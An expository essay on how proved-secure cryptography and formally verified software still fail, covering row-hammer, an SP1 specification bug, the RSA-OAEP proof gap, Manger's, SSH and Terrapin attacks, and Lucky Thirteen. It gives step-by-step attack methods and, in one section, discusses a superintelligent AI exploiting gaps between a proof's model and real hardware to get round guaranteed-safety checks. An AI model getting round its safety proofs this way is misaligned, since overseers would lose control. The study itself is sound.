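# Failures of provably secure cryptography and verified systems, and what they imply for guaranteed AI safety

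## What a proof about a system establishes

Provable security and formal verification both rely on proving theorems about computer systems. In provable security, a branch of cryptography, researchers prove that anyone who could break an encryption scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long believed to be hard. In formal verification, engineers prove that a program or design meets a precise statement of what it should do, and a computer checks every step of the proof.

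Both practices try to improve on trial and error. According to *Technical Perspective*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, until the 1980s cryptographers trusted a scheme for as long as nobody had broken it, and the attack could come too late. Software testing has a similar limit because it runs a program on only a sample of inputs, while a proof covers every execution that the specification allows. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), which argues for proofs about medical-device software, cites the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro, whose control logic engineers proved before writing it as code. It also cites the space probe Deep Space 1, where formal analysis before launch found five timing faults that the developers said testing would have missed.

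Proofs of this sort used to take experts years. That has changed quickly: Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The programmer Alperen Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made the practice mainstream, and adds that systems with such proofs can still have bugs. To see how, one has to look at the form the theorems take. Nearly all of them fit one sentence:

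> If the system behaves as the model M describes, and the assumptions A hold, then the system has the property P.

A proof about a system shows that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, but no proof can settle whether those assumptions are true of a particular machine. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, distinguish theorems, which are deductive and concern a formal model, from claims that a real computer is secure, which are inductive and rest on observation. Their example is row-hammer, an attack in which a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Models of computers usually include the assumption that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Row-hammer makes that assumption false of the hardware, but it refutes no theorem, because the theorem is about the model.

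When experts call a system "secure", they generally mean that it withstands every attack available to an adversary with specified powers. Murray and van Oorschot suspect that non-experts take the word to mean that the system withstands every possible attack.

### Security games and reductions

Cryptographers define security with a game. Shoup (2004) describes it as a contest between an adversary, which may be any efficient algorithm, and a benign party called the challenger. In the encryption game in cryptographer Mihir Bellare's lecture slides, the challenger picks a secret key and tosses a coin. The adversary then submits pairs of equal-length messages, one pair at a time, and can choose each pair based on the earlier answers. The challenger encrypts the left message of every pair if the coin came up heads, or the right message if it came up tails, and returns the ciphertext. An oracle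 is a black box that answers queries in this way without revealing the key inside it. At the end, the adversary guesses how the coin fell.

This game detects many kinds of leak. If a ciphertext revealed even the first bit of the message, the adversary could submit two messages with different first bits and win. The messages must have equal length because encryption of this kind does not hide length. Any scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext also fails, because the adversary can submit the pair (M, M), then the pair (M, N), and answer "left" if the two ciphertexts match.

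An adversary's *advantage* measures how well it plays. Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, gives the formula for a related game about random-looking numbers, and it carries over directly:

advantage = | Pr[it answers "right" when the coin says right] − Pr[it answers "right" when the coin says left] |

An adversary that guesses blindly has advantage 0, and one that is always correct has advantage 1. An adversary that is correct three times in four, whichever way the coin fell, has advantage 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A scheme is secure in this game if every efficient adversary has negligible advantage.

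Nobody can test a scheme against every efficient adversary, so cryptographers argue by *reduction*, showing how to turn any successful adversary into a solver for a hard problem. ElGamal encryption is a short example. It uses a group, here a finite set of numbers that one can multiply and divide, with a fixed element g whose powers include every element of the set. The receiver picks a secret number x and publishes g^x. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random r and sends the pair (g^r, m × g^(xr)). To decrypt it, the receiver raises g^r to the power x and divides the second part by the result, which leaves m. The hard problem, called Decisional Diffie–Hellman, is to tell, given g^a, g^b and a third element Z, whether Z is g^(ab) or a random element.

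Now suppose that some adversary wins the game against ElGamal with advantage ε, using one pair of messages. (It needs no help to encrypt anything else, because the encryption key is public.) A solver for the hard problem can use it like this:

1. Hand the adversary g^a as the public key.
2. When the adversary submits its two messages, toss a coin to choose one of them, m, and return the pair (g^b, m × Z).
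3. If the adversary guesses the coin correctly, answer "Z is g^(ab)". Otherwise answer "Z is random".

If Z is g^(ab), the adversary has received a valid ElGamal ciphertext and guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε/2. If Z is random, then m × Z is random whichever message was encrypted, so the adversary guesses correctly with probability 1/2. The solver therefore tells the two cases apart with advantage ε/2. If no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at Decisional Diffie–Hellman, then ε must be negligible.

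The argument is sound for the game as defined. But if the adversary can also have any ciphertext decrypted except the one it must attack, it can break ElGamal with a single request. It multiplies the second part of the ciphertext by g, asks for the decryption of the result, and divides the answer by g. Cryptographers call the original game a chosen-plaintext attack and the stronger one a chosen-ciphertext attack. Which one matches reality depends on what the receiver's software reveals. *Technical Perspective* notes that researchers found several attacks on ElGamal as used in OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting email. Some worked because different programs implemented the standard in incompatible ways. Another recovered the decryption key from physical traces of the computation.

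### Specifications and machine-checked proofs

Boneh and Shoup (2016) warn in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that a single programming error can undo the strongest encryption scheme. Formal verification deals with the program itself, proving that its code (the *implementation*) meets a precise statement of what the program should do (the *specification*).

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give an example small enough to check by hand. They verified parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library inside Windows, and one of their illustrations is a simplified routine from ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. It finds the remainder when x is divided by 3329 without using a division:

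```
reduce(x):
    k = (x × 1290168) / 2^32, rounded down
    return x − k × 3329
```

The specification requires that if x is less than 6658, the routine finishes without crashing and returns the remainder of x divided by 3329. The proof has two cases. When x is at most 3328, the product in the second line is at most 4,293,679,104, which is less than 2^32, so k is 0 and the routine returns x. When x is between 3329 and 6657, the product is between 2^32 and 2 × 2^32, so k is 1 and the routine returns x − 3329. Both answers are right, and no intermediate number is too large for a 64-bit machine or falls below zero.

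A person or an AI agent writes such an argument in the language of a *proof assistant*, software for writing proofs and checking them mechanically. Ho and colleagues used one called Lean. A small core program, the proof kernel, accepts or rejects each proof, so it does not matter who wrote the proof or how long it is. This allowed the team to hand most of the proving to AI agents. Their 237,000 lines of Lean cover 16,700 lines of program code.

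The theorem applies only when x is less than 6658. The routine happens to work for larger numbers too, up to 2,173,835, but at 2,173,836 it computes −1 instead of 3328. Depending on the compiler's settings, the program then either crashes or continues with an enormous wrong number. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't help a programmer who calls the routine with that input.

The result also depends on the *trusted computing base*, which is everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the proved property to hold in practice. For SymCrypt, Ho and colleagues list the Rust compiler, the two tools that translate Rust code into Lean, the Lean kernel and some faster proof procedures, their descriptions of certain processor instructions, the hardware, and their transcription of the official standards into Lean. They also state that the theorems cover only the correctness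 of the code's results. The programmers wrote the code so that its running time should not depend on secrets, but the team checks for leaks by testing, not by proof.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) uses the term *verification boundary* for the line between code that has a machine-checked proof and code that people trust without one. Developers may advertise a library as verified when only some of its code has such a proof.

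### Five ways a proved system can fail

Each part of the statement "if M and A, then P" can be wrong in a different way, and so can the reasoning from M and A to P.

The attacker may see or do something that the model omits. Suppose a bank proves that its encrypted messages hide the size of every transfer, but an eavesdropper works out the size from how long the server takes to reply. The reply time is a *side channel*, a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals secret data. Power consumption and the contents of a shared cache are other common side channels. Such omissions can be hard to spot even for someone who reads the model. Murray and van Oorschot examined a proof that programs on a certain ARM processor cannot leak information to one another. The model covered each instruction's effects on registers, memory and a few other pieces of state, but it had no clock, so the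 theorem applied only to attackers who cannot measure time. A reader would have had to work this out from about 7,000 lines of definitions.

A different failure occurs when a stated assumption turns out to be false in use. For example, the makers of a hospital pump might prove its controller correct on the assumption that the battery never drops below ten volts, and a ward might then run the pump on an old battery that does. Operators can enforce some assumptions, such as a configuration setting, but not others, such as those about hardware or attackers. An assumption can also hide a bug from the people doing the proof. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes such a case in SP1 Hypercube, a system for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Its developers announced Lean proofs for 62 processor instructions. The official rule for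 one jump instruction requires the processor to set the last bit of the target address to zero, but SP1 skipped that step. The proof still succeeded because the theorem assumed that the address was already a multiple of four, in which case the step changes nothing. A standard set of conformance tests exposed the bug. Gunton thinks the practical harm may be small, since compilers almost never produce addresses that the step would change. However, the headline claim was "correctness", even though the assumption was visible in the code.

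Faults can also occur in components outside the proof. An election office might prove the source code of its counting program correct and then compile it with an unproved compiler that drops the last vote in every batch. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives some evidence of how common such faults are. It reviews nine years of HACL\*, a cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped to build and that Firefox and Linux use. The library has 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Most of the bugs that users found were in the connecting code. This is a developer's account of his own project, but the pattern is what one would expect if the proofs were preventing bugs in the code they cover.

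Bhargavan reports two cases in which the error was in the specification that the code was proved against. A specification can also be correct but leave out most of what people care about. For example, if it requires only that a sorting routine return its output in ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list provably satisfies it. The proof checker doesn't catch either problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools, observes that a misstated theorem passes the check and establishes nothing.

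*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to the proofs for 123 libraries. To avoid writing specifications by hand, Anthropic and its partner, the company Theorem, reused the libraries' existing test programs and proved that each one never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. *Pre-QED* describes an invented library for reading data in pieces, with a test program that opens the data, reads once and closes it. A proof that this test program never crashes would be correct. But a user who has 64 bytes of data and reads 40 bytes twice will read 16 bytes past the end, because the library checks each request against the total size instead of what is left. The example shows that the theorem would not exclude such a bug, though it does not show that any of the 123 libraries contains one.

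Last, the proof or its checker may be wrong. If a bug lets a checker accept a proof that 0 equals 1, an engineer could unknowingly rely on that result to prove that her autopilot never stalls. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so one such fault can be enough to prove anything. Gunton points out that axioms, which a proof assistant accepts without proof, carry the same risk. Many proofs in cryptography are checked only by human readers, and some published ones have turned out to contain errors.

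A proof is still useful because it lets reviewers stop worrying about large parts of a system and focus on the proof's assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume*, a page by the developers of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, acknowledges that some of these assumptions will always concern the physical world. People have to check those by other means. Murray and van Oorschot leave open the harder question of how much a proof is still worth when one assumption on a long list fails.

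### Why AI safety researchers argue over this record

Some AI safety researchers propose to run powerful AI systems only with a mathematical proof that they will not cause certain harms. The most ambitious hope for guarantees that would hold even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because no amount of intelligence can make a valid theorem false. Sceptics reply that an attacker can instead exploit differences between the theorem's model and the actual machine, and that a superintelligence would presumably be better than people at finding them. Both camps look for evidence in cryptography and verified software, where engineers have relied on such theorems against clever attackers. They disagree about whether the failures in those fields came from careless modelling, which better methods could fix, or from a limitation of any proof about the physical world.

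## RSA-OAEP and SSH: proven encryption broken through its error behaviour

In a chosen-ciphertext game, each decryption request returns either a message or a single signal that the ciphertext is invalid. Real software usually runs several checks in turn and stops at the first that fails. An error message, a delay or a closed connection can sometimes reveal to an outsider which check failed. This difference led to attacks on RSA-OAEP, a standard method for encrypting short secrets such as keys, and on SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote servers. Cryptographers had published security proofs for RSA-OAEP and for lightly modified versions of SSH.

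### How RSA-OAEP hides a message

An RSA public key consists of a large number n and an exponent e. Anyone can encrypt a number m smaller than n by computing m^e and keeping the remainder after division by n. The receiver reverses this with a secret exponent d. On its own, RSA has a weakness much like ElGamal's. An attacker can multiply the ciphertext of m by 2^e to get a ciphertext that decrypts to 2m, then ask for its decryption and halve the answer to recover m.

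Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding, or OAEP, prevents this by scrambling the message before the sender applies RSA. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced it in 1994. It uses two public hash functions, G and H, which turn any input into a random-looking string of bits. The symbol ⊕ below stands for combining two strings bit by bit, so that combining with the same string twice restores the original. To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random string r and computes:

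```
s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by a block of zeros)
t = H(s) ⊕ r
ciphertext = RSA applied to (s followed by t)
```

The receiver undoes RSA to get s and t, computes r = H(s) ⊕ t, and then computes G(r) ⊕ s, which should be the message followed by the zeros. If the zeros are missing, the receiver rejects the ciphertext. Only the RSA step needs the secret key. G and H are public, so anyone who learns s and t can do the rest.

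If an attacker multiplies the ciphertext by 2^e, the receiver gets a different s and t, and therefore a different r, so G(r) is unrelated to the value the sender used. The zeros almost certainly disappear and the receiver rejects the ciphertext. The attacker learns nothing, provided that the rejection itself leaks no information.

### The gap in the proof

Cryptographers widely believed that Bellare and Rogaway had proved OAEP secure against an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the adversary can keep requesting decryptions of other ciphertexts after seeing the target ciphertext. The supposed theorem covered RSA and every other one-way trapdoor permutation, a function that anyone can compute but only the key's owner can undo. It used the random oracle model, which treats the hash functions G and H as random functions that everyone, including the adversary, must query.

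*OAEP Reconsidered* (Shoup, 2001) showed that no such proof existed. The 1994 paper proves a property called plaintext awareness, which means roughly that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without knowing the message inside. It then claims, without proof, that this property implies security against chosen-ciphertext attack. The implication holds if the adversary must stop requesting decryptions before receiving the target ciphertext, but the argument has a gap for adaptive attacks, where the adversary can keep requesting decryptions of other ciphertexts afterwards.

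The flaw is in how Bellare and Rogaway's reduction answers decryption requests. It has to do this without the secret key, so it records every value the adversary feeds into G and H. An adversary who builds a valid ciphertext from scratch has to compute G(r) and H(s), so both r and s have been recorded, and the reduction can find the message by trying every pair. If no pair fits, it rejects the ciphertext.

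But an adversary might instead build its ciphertext by altering the target. If it can do this without changing r, it never has to compute G(r), because the challenger already did so when it made the target. Then r never enters the table, and the reduction rejects a ciphertext that a real receiver would decrypt.

Shoup described a function for which this happens. It leaves s readable and scrambles only t, in such a way that anyone can turn the scrambled form of t into the scrambled form of t ⊕ δ, for any δ they choose. The function is still one-way, because nobody without the key can recover t. Against OAEP with this function, the adversary can do the following:

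1. Read s from the target and flip some of its message bits by combining it with a pattern Δ. Call the result s′.
2. Change the scrambled t by H(s) ⊕ H(s′). This cancels the change in H, so the receiver will compute the same r as before.
3. Request the decryption, which is x ⊕ Δ, and combine it with Δ to get x.

Nobody knows whether a function with these properties exists, but Shoup proved that one exists in a hypothetical setting where everyone has access to a certain oracle. Standard reductions treat the adversary and the function as black boxes, so they would have to work in that setting too. Therefore, no standard reduction can prove OAEP secure for every one-way trapdoor permutation.

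None of this broke RSA-OAEP. Shoup sketched a proof for RSA with exponent e = 3, and Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues soon proved the result for every exponent. They assumed that an attacker who sees a ciphertext cannot recover even the s part of its contents. Shoup's function fails this condition because it reveals s. For RSA, the condition is equivalent to ordinary one-wayness, so the proof needs no new assumption about RSA. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2004) stress in the journal version that Shoup had made a proof from one-wayness alone very unlikely, but had not ruled out proofs from stronger assumptions.

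The repaired proof guaranteed little for the 1024-bit keys then in use. According to Shoup, it converts an adversary with advantage ε into a slow RSA solver that succeeds with probability about ε². An adversary with an advantage of one in a thousand would give a solver that works about once in a million attempts. Shoup proposed a modified scheme, OAEP+, with a complete proof for every one-way trapdoor permutation and a more efficient reduction.

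Bellare and Rogaway's theorem was true, but the stronger claim people attributed to them had not been proved. That claim turned out to be correct for RSA, but "essentially by accident, rather than by design", as Shoup put it. Until the proof was repaired, the industry standard that adopted OAEP in 1998 depended on an incomplete argument.

### Manger's attack

The repaired theorem concerns a receiver that returns either the message or a rejection. In the same year, Manger showed in *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* how to decrypt messages when the receiver reveals slightly more.

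The trouble came from fitting byte strings into RSA's arithmetic, which works on numbers smaller than n. The standard, PKCS #1 version 2.0, therefore makes the padded string one byte shorter than n. If n is k bytes long, every valid padded string is a number below B = 2^(8(k−1)). After undoing RSA, the receiver first checks that the number is below B. If it is, the receiver undoes the padding and looks for the zeros. A failure at either stage should produce the same response, "decryption error".

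Manger assumed an attacker who can tell the two failures apart. The attacker has captured a ciphertext c and wants the padded number m inside it. For any multiplier f, the attacker can compute f^e × c, which decrypts to the remainder when f × m is divided by n. The attacker sends this to the receiver and learns from the response whether the remainder is below B.

A small example shows how the attacker can use these answers. Let n be 3233 and B be 1000, to keep the numbers in decimal. The padded number is 347, but at the start the attacker knows only that it lies between 0 and 999.

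| Multiplier f | Remainder of f × 347 (hidden from the attacker) | Below 1000? | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 694 | yes | 0–499 |
| 4 | 1388 | no | 250–499 |
| 8 | 2776 | no | 250–404 |
| 10 | 237 | yes | 324–404 |
| 20 | 474 | yes | 324–373 |
| 40 | 948 | yes | 324–348 |
| 80 | 1896 | no | 336–348 |
| 164 | 1947 | no | 342–348 |
| 331 | 1702 | no | 345–348 |
| 666 | 1559 | no | 347–348 |
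| 1994 | 56 | yes | 347 |

With the multiplier 2, the product is at most 1998, which is less than n, so the remainder is the product itself. It is below 1000 exactly when m is below 500. With the multiplier 8, the remaining candidates give products from 2000 to 3992. Products below 3233 equal their remainders, so those remainders are all above 1000. Products from 3233 to 3992 leave remainders from 0 to 759, all below 1000. The answer "no" therefore means that 8m is less than 3233, so m is at most 404.

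From the multiplier 20 onwards, the attacker chooses each f so that the possible products span a range about 2B wide with a single threshold near the middle. Each answer then rules out roughly half the candidates.

For a 1024-bit key, B is 2^1016, so the halving takes about 1,016 requests. The stage corresponding to the multipliers 8 and 10 typically takes around 100 more, because a real n is usually 128 to 256 times as large as B. Manger put the total at about 1,100 requests, or 2,200 for a 2048-bit key. The attack does not reveal the secret key, but an attacker who has m can undo the padding using only the public functions G and H.

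The standard had adopted OAEP to stop attacks of this kind. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt messages under the previous padding with about a million requests. According to version 2.0 of the standard, a chosen-ciphertext attack would be ineffective against the new scheme. But if an implementation leaked the result of the size check, the new padding was about a thousand times easier to attack than the old one.

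The standard partly stated the crucial assumption, since it instructed programmers to make the two error messages the same. Manger argued that many would still fail to hide the difference. A misspelt word or an extra full stop in one message could reveal it, as could a detailed entry in a log file that many employees can read. Timing could also reveal it, because the second check starts later. The standard allowed the sender to attach a string of any length, which many programs would hash only after the size check had succeeded. An attacker could make this string ten megabytes long and, Manger suggested, time the responses with a wristwatch. A later draft of the standard added that the running time must not reveal which error occurred.

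Manger argued from the design and did not report attacking a deployed product, so his paper does not show how many systems leaked. He also showed that the scheme's proof would no longer apply after an easy repair, in which the receiver ignores the top byte of the decrypted number and so skips the size check. Somebody might then be able to change that byte and get a second valid ciphertext for the same message, which the proof rules out.

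The plaintext-awareness theorem and the repaired theorem both assume a receiver that rejects ciphertexts in only one way. Manger's attack refutes neither theorem, because it relies on a receiver that rejects them in two different ways.

### What the first SSH proof covered

SSH sends data in packets. Each packet contains a four-byte field giving its length, a one-byte field giving the amount of padding, the message, and random padding. In the original design, SSH encrypts all of this, including the length, so that an eavesdropper cannot easily see where one packet ends and the next begins. It also attaches a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that depends on a secret key and the packet's contents and position in the stream. If anyone changes, reorders or deletes packets, the tag should no longer match.

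For many years, most SSH connections used a form of encryption called CBC mode. It encrypts the data in blocks, typically of 16 bytes, and mixes each block with the ciphertext of the previous one. If F is the encryption function for a single block, then:

```
encryption:  c[i] = F(c[i−1] ⊕ p[i])
decryption:  p[i] = c[i−1] ⊕ F⁻¹(c[i])
```

SSH mixes the first block of a packet with the last ciphertext block of the previous packet.

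Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) confirmed in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* that this design was insecure by the standards of theoretical cryptography. An attacker who knew which block would be mixed into the next packet could find out which of two chosen messages the packet contained. They proposed several small changes and proved that the changed versions protected privacy and integrity against chosen-ciphertext attacks. One version, SSH-$NPC, kept CBC mode but began each packet with a fresh random block. Another, SSH-CTR, used counter mode, which encrypts successive values of a counter and combines the results with the message.

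In a draft standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) told programmers that an application with the recommended changes "will provably resist" chosen-ciphertext attacks, among others. Counter mode for SSH entered the internet standards track the following year, in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Encryption Modes* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2006).

### An attack through the length field

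A computer that receives an SSH packet cannot check the MAC until the whole packet has arrived. To know how much data to wait for, it must decrypt the length field first. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), turned this into an attack on CBC mode:

1. The attacker records an encrypted block c\* from the connection, along with the block before it.
2. When the connection is quiet, the attacker sends c\* to the server as if it were the first block of a new packet.
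3. The server decrypts the block, reads its first 32 bits as a packet length, and waits for that much data.
4. The attacker sends random data, one block at a time, until the server checks the MAC, finds it wrong and closes the connection.

The amount of data that the server accepted reveals the number it read as the length, and so the first 32 bits of what it decrypted. Call the decrypted block p′. The decryption formula gives:

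```
p′ = (last ciphertext block before the injected one) ⊕ F⁻¹(c*)
p* = (ciphertext block originally before c*) ⊕ F⁻¹(c*)
```

Here p\* is the secret block the attacker wants. Combining the two lines removes F⁻¹(c\*), and the other two ciphertext blocks are visible on the network, so the attacker can calculate the first 32 bits of p\*, or about four typed characters.

If the server accepted any length, this would always work, although it would take about 2^27 blocks on average. OpenSSH, by far the most common SSH program at the time, checked the length before waiting for more data. It required a number between 5 and 2^18, which a random block satisfies only if its first 14 bits are all zero, and then a total that was a whole number of blocks. If the first check failed, OpenSSH sent an error message. If only the second failed, it closed the connection without one. The attacker could tell these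 outcomes apart, with the following results:

- With probability 2^−14, or about 1 in 16,000, the block passed the first check and the attacker learned 14 bits of the secret.
- With probability 2^−18, or about 1 in 262,000, it passed both checks and the attacker could go on to recover 32 bits.

Every failed attempt ended the connection, so the attack was most useful against a secret, such as a password, that a program sends at the same position in many connections. By choosing when to make each attempt, the attacker could then recover 32 bits of the secret using at most 2^14 + 2^4 = 16,400 connections.

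The team tested the attack on OpenSSH 4.7. To save time, they first modified the server so that random blocks would pass the length check more often, and they reliably recovered 32 bits. Against an unmodified server, they recovered 14 bits several times but did not recover 32 bits in the time available. The attack broke a widely used program, but few attackers would have found it a convenient way to read traffic.

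The attack is more damaging as evidence about the proof. In the 2002 model by Bellare and colleagues, decryption takes a complete ciphertext and returns either a message or a single error symbol. They recognised that decryption could fail at different stages, but the adversary in their model receives the same symbol each time. The model also omits the length field. According to Albrecht and colleagues, SSH-$NPC would have been at least as vulnerable as ordinary SSH if someone had added it to OpenSSH in the natural way. An attacker could even win the basic security game by telling with certainty which of two chosen messages had been encrypted. The attacker would choose one message with a block that begins with a valid length and another whose corresponding block begins with zeros, then replay the encrypted block at the start of a packet. The server would wait for more data if the block began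 with a valid length and disconnect if it began with zeros.

SSH-CTR and two other proven versions resisted the attack, though the old proof did not show why. Paterson and Watson later wrote in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (2010) that the attacks "partially invalidate" the 2002 analysis. That is a fair judgment of how well the analysis described SSH, but the theorem about SSH-$NPC is still true in its model, where no adversary can deliver part of a packet and observe what happens.

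### A finer model and a new timing attack

Paterson and Watson built a model that included what the 2002 model had left out. The adversary can deliver a ciphertext in pieces, which the receiver buffers until it has enough to continue. The model also includes the encrypted length field and OpenSSH's error handling. They proved in this model that SSH in counter mode keeps messages confidential under chosen-ciphertext attack. This gave programmers a much better reason to trust counter mode than the fact that one attack had failed against it.

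OpenSSH had meanwhile made counter mode its preferred choice and added defences to CBC mode for computers that still needed it. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, 2016) described an attack that got past these defences by measuring how long the server spent computing the MAC, instead of counting the bytes it accepted. Like the earlier attack, it recovered a little plaintext with low probability. Researchers had already used a similar timing difference against TLS, which protects web traffic.

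They also scanned the internet and found about 17 million SSH servers. Some 20,000 OpenSSH servers were vulnerable to the new attack. Another 130,980 were still vulnerable to the 2009 attack seven years after its publication, along with 886,449 servers running Dropbear, a smaller SSH program often found in devices such as routers.

By then OpenSSH offered newer encryption modes that nobody had properly analysed for SSH. One of them, ChaCha20-Poly1305, had become the default in 2015. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues proved that ChaCha20-Poly1305, AES-GCM and encrypt-then-MAC all provide confidentiality and integrity, even when an attacker delivers ciphertexts in fragments. In encrypt-then-MAC, the MAC covers the ciphertext instead of the original message. To make the results realistic, they extracted detailed descriptions of the three modes from OpenSSH's code. They also reported that none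 of the modes hides packet boundaries from an active attacker or meets their definition of resistance to denial-of-service attacks.

### Terrapin

Slides presented at the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, list the 2016 paper among earlier analyses of SSH and then say "So we all thought it was safe". They next list an attack that Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk found against two of the three newly proven modes (*Terrapin Attack*, 2023).

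Terrapin lets an attacker delete packets from the start of an encrypted connection without either side noticing. SSH is supposed to prevent this by having the client and server each count the packets they send and receive. Every MAC depends on the current count, so if a packet disappears, the counts differ and the next MAC fails. But the counting starts before encryption, during the *handshake*, in which the two sides agree on keys. SSH does not reset the counters when encryption starts, and the server's signature on the handshake does not cover every message in it.

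An attacker who controls the network between client and server can exploit this in two steps:

1. During the handshake, insert a message of the type IGNORE, which every SSH program must accept and discard. The client has now counted one more packet than the server has sent.
2. After encryption has started, delete the server's first encrypted packet. The server has now sent one more packet, so the two counts agree again.

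Later packets then pass the integrity check. The attacker can delete more packets by inserting more messages. This works every time against ChaCha20-Poly1305 if the attacker knows the lengths of the deleted packets. With encrypt-then-MAC, the MACs also remain valid, but the next packet decrypts to partly or wholly random data. A practical attack therefore succeeds only some of the time with CBC and rarely with counter mode. AES-GCM is immune because it departs from the SSH standard and uses its own counter, which the attacker cannot influence during the handshake. The older arrangement, which computes the MAC over the unencrypted message, is also immune because the random data makes the MAC fail.

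The attacker learns neither the keys nor the contents of the connection. But the first packets often include a list of optional features that the server supports. By deleting this list, an attacker could make the client use older signature algorithms, or switch off a defence in OpenSSH 9.5 against guessing what someone types from the timing of their keystrokes. The consequences were worse in another program, AsyncSSH, where flaws let an attacker with an account on the same server log the victim into a session that the attacker controlled.

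Bäumer and colleagues found that 71.6% of SSH servers on the internet supported a vulnerable mode and 63.2% preferred one. They notified 33 vendors, and 28 had released a fix by February 2024.

The 2016 proofs covered the integrity of the packet stream, which is the property Terrapin breaks. They failed to exclude the attack because they assumed that both counters are zero when encryption begins, which is false in the affected modes. This assumption is not visible in the published paper, which omits the relevant pseudocode; the pseudocode appears in a separate document by one of the authors. The 2002 analysis makes the same assumption, although the counter mode it recommended happens to be immune.

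The 2016 theorem is still true of an encryption scheme whose counters start at zero. But Albrecht and colleagues also wrote that their proofs held for the modes as OpenSSH implemented them, and that claim about a real program was wrong on this point.

Computer-checked proofs about SSH had not exposed the problem either. Bäumer and colleagues describe one that David Cadé and Bruno Blanchet produced with the tool CryptoVerif. It established that the client is talking to the right server and that the session key stays secret, but it did not address the integrity of the packets that follow. CryptoVerif also could not represent a counter that changes over time.

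In 2015, the cryptographer Cédric Fournet noticed the same weakness in a draft of TLS 1.3 and warned the group designing the protocol that an attacker might be able to delete the first packets of a connection. The group changed the draft so that the counters return to zero whenever new keys come into use, but SSH kept its counters running for another eight years.

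## Constant-time code on processors that leak anyway

The web protocol TLS long used CBC mode, much as SSH did. Kenneth Paterson and others had proved this form of TLS encryption secure, on the stated condition that a receiver never reveals why a decryption failed. In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson reported that none of the TLS programs they examined fully met the condition. The programs sent the same error message for every failure, but the time they took to send it depended on the decrypted data.

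### Lucky Thirteen

A TLS sender computes a MAC over 13 bytes of header followed by the message. It appends the MAC, which is 20 bytes with the common algorithm HMAC-SHA-1, and then adds padding to fill the last 16-byte block. The padding is one byte with the value 0, or two bytes with the value 1, or three bytes with the value 2, and so on. The receiver decrypts everything, removes the padding and checks the MAC.

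Some early TLS programs skipped the MAC check when the padding was malformed, so they reported that error sooner. This let an attacker learn which check had failed and use that to decrypt messages, as in Manger's attack on RSA-OAEP. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 of the TLS standard therefore told programmers to always check a MAC, treating a message with malformed padding as if it had no padding. The standard acknowledged that a small timing difference would remain, but described it as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

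The difference exists because HMAC-SHA-1 processes data in 64-byte chunks and calls an internal routine once for each chunk. Including fixed overhead, it makes four calls for an input of up to 55 bytes and five for 56 to 119 bytes.

Suppose the attacker wants to read a secret block P\*, and has recorded its ciphertext C\* and the ciphertext block C′ before it. The attacker builds a message of four encrypted blocks that ends with C′ ⊕ Δ and C\*, where Δ is a pattern of the attacker's choice. By the CBC formula, the receiver decrypts the last block to P\* ⊕ Δ. There are then three possibilities:

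| How P\* ⊕ Δ ends | Padding removed | Input to the MAC | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a single 0 byte | 1 byte | 13 + 43 = 56 bytes | 5 |
| With valid padding of two or more bytes | at least 2 bytes | at most 13 + 42 = 55 bytes | 4 |
| With anything else | none | 13 + 44 = 57 bytes | 5 |

The MAC is wrong in every case, but the server reports the error slightly sooner when it makes only four calls. One call takes 500 to 1,000 processor cycles, or about 0.3 to 0.5 microseconds on the server that AlFardan and Paterson tested. A quick response usually means that P\* ⊕ Δ ends with two bytes of value 1, which gives the attacker the last two bytes of P\*. Finding the right Δ takes at most 2^16 guesses, and each of the remaining 14 bytes then takes at most 2^8.

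As in the SSH attack, every guess ends the connection, so the attacker needs a secret that recurs across many connections. Random network delays are much larger than the signal, so the attacker must repeat each guess about 128 times, which brings the total for one block to 2^23 (about 8.4 million) connections. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that this would take 64 hours from the same local network, but they did not run the full attack on TLS. They did recover single bytes reliably with 2^16 connections when they already knew the neighbouring byte. They estimated that recovering a web cookie would take 2^13 connections per byte if a malicious script in the victim's browser opened the connections.

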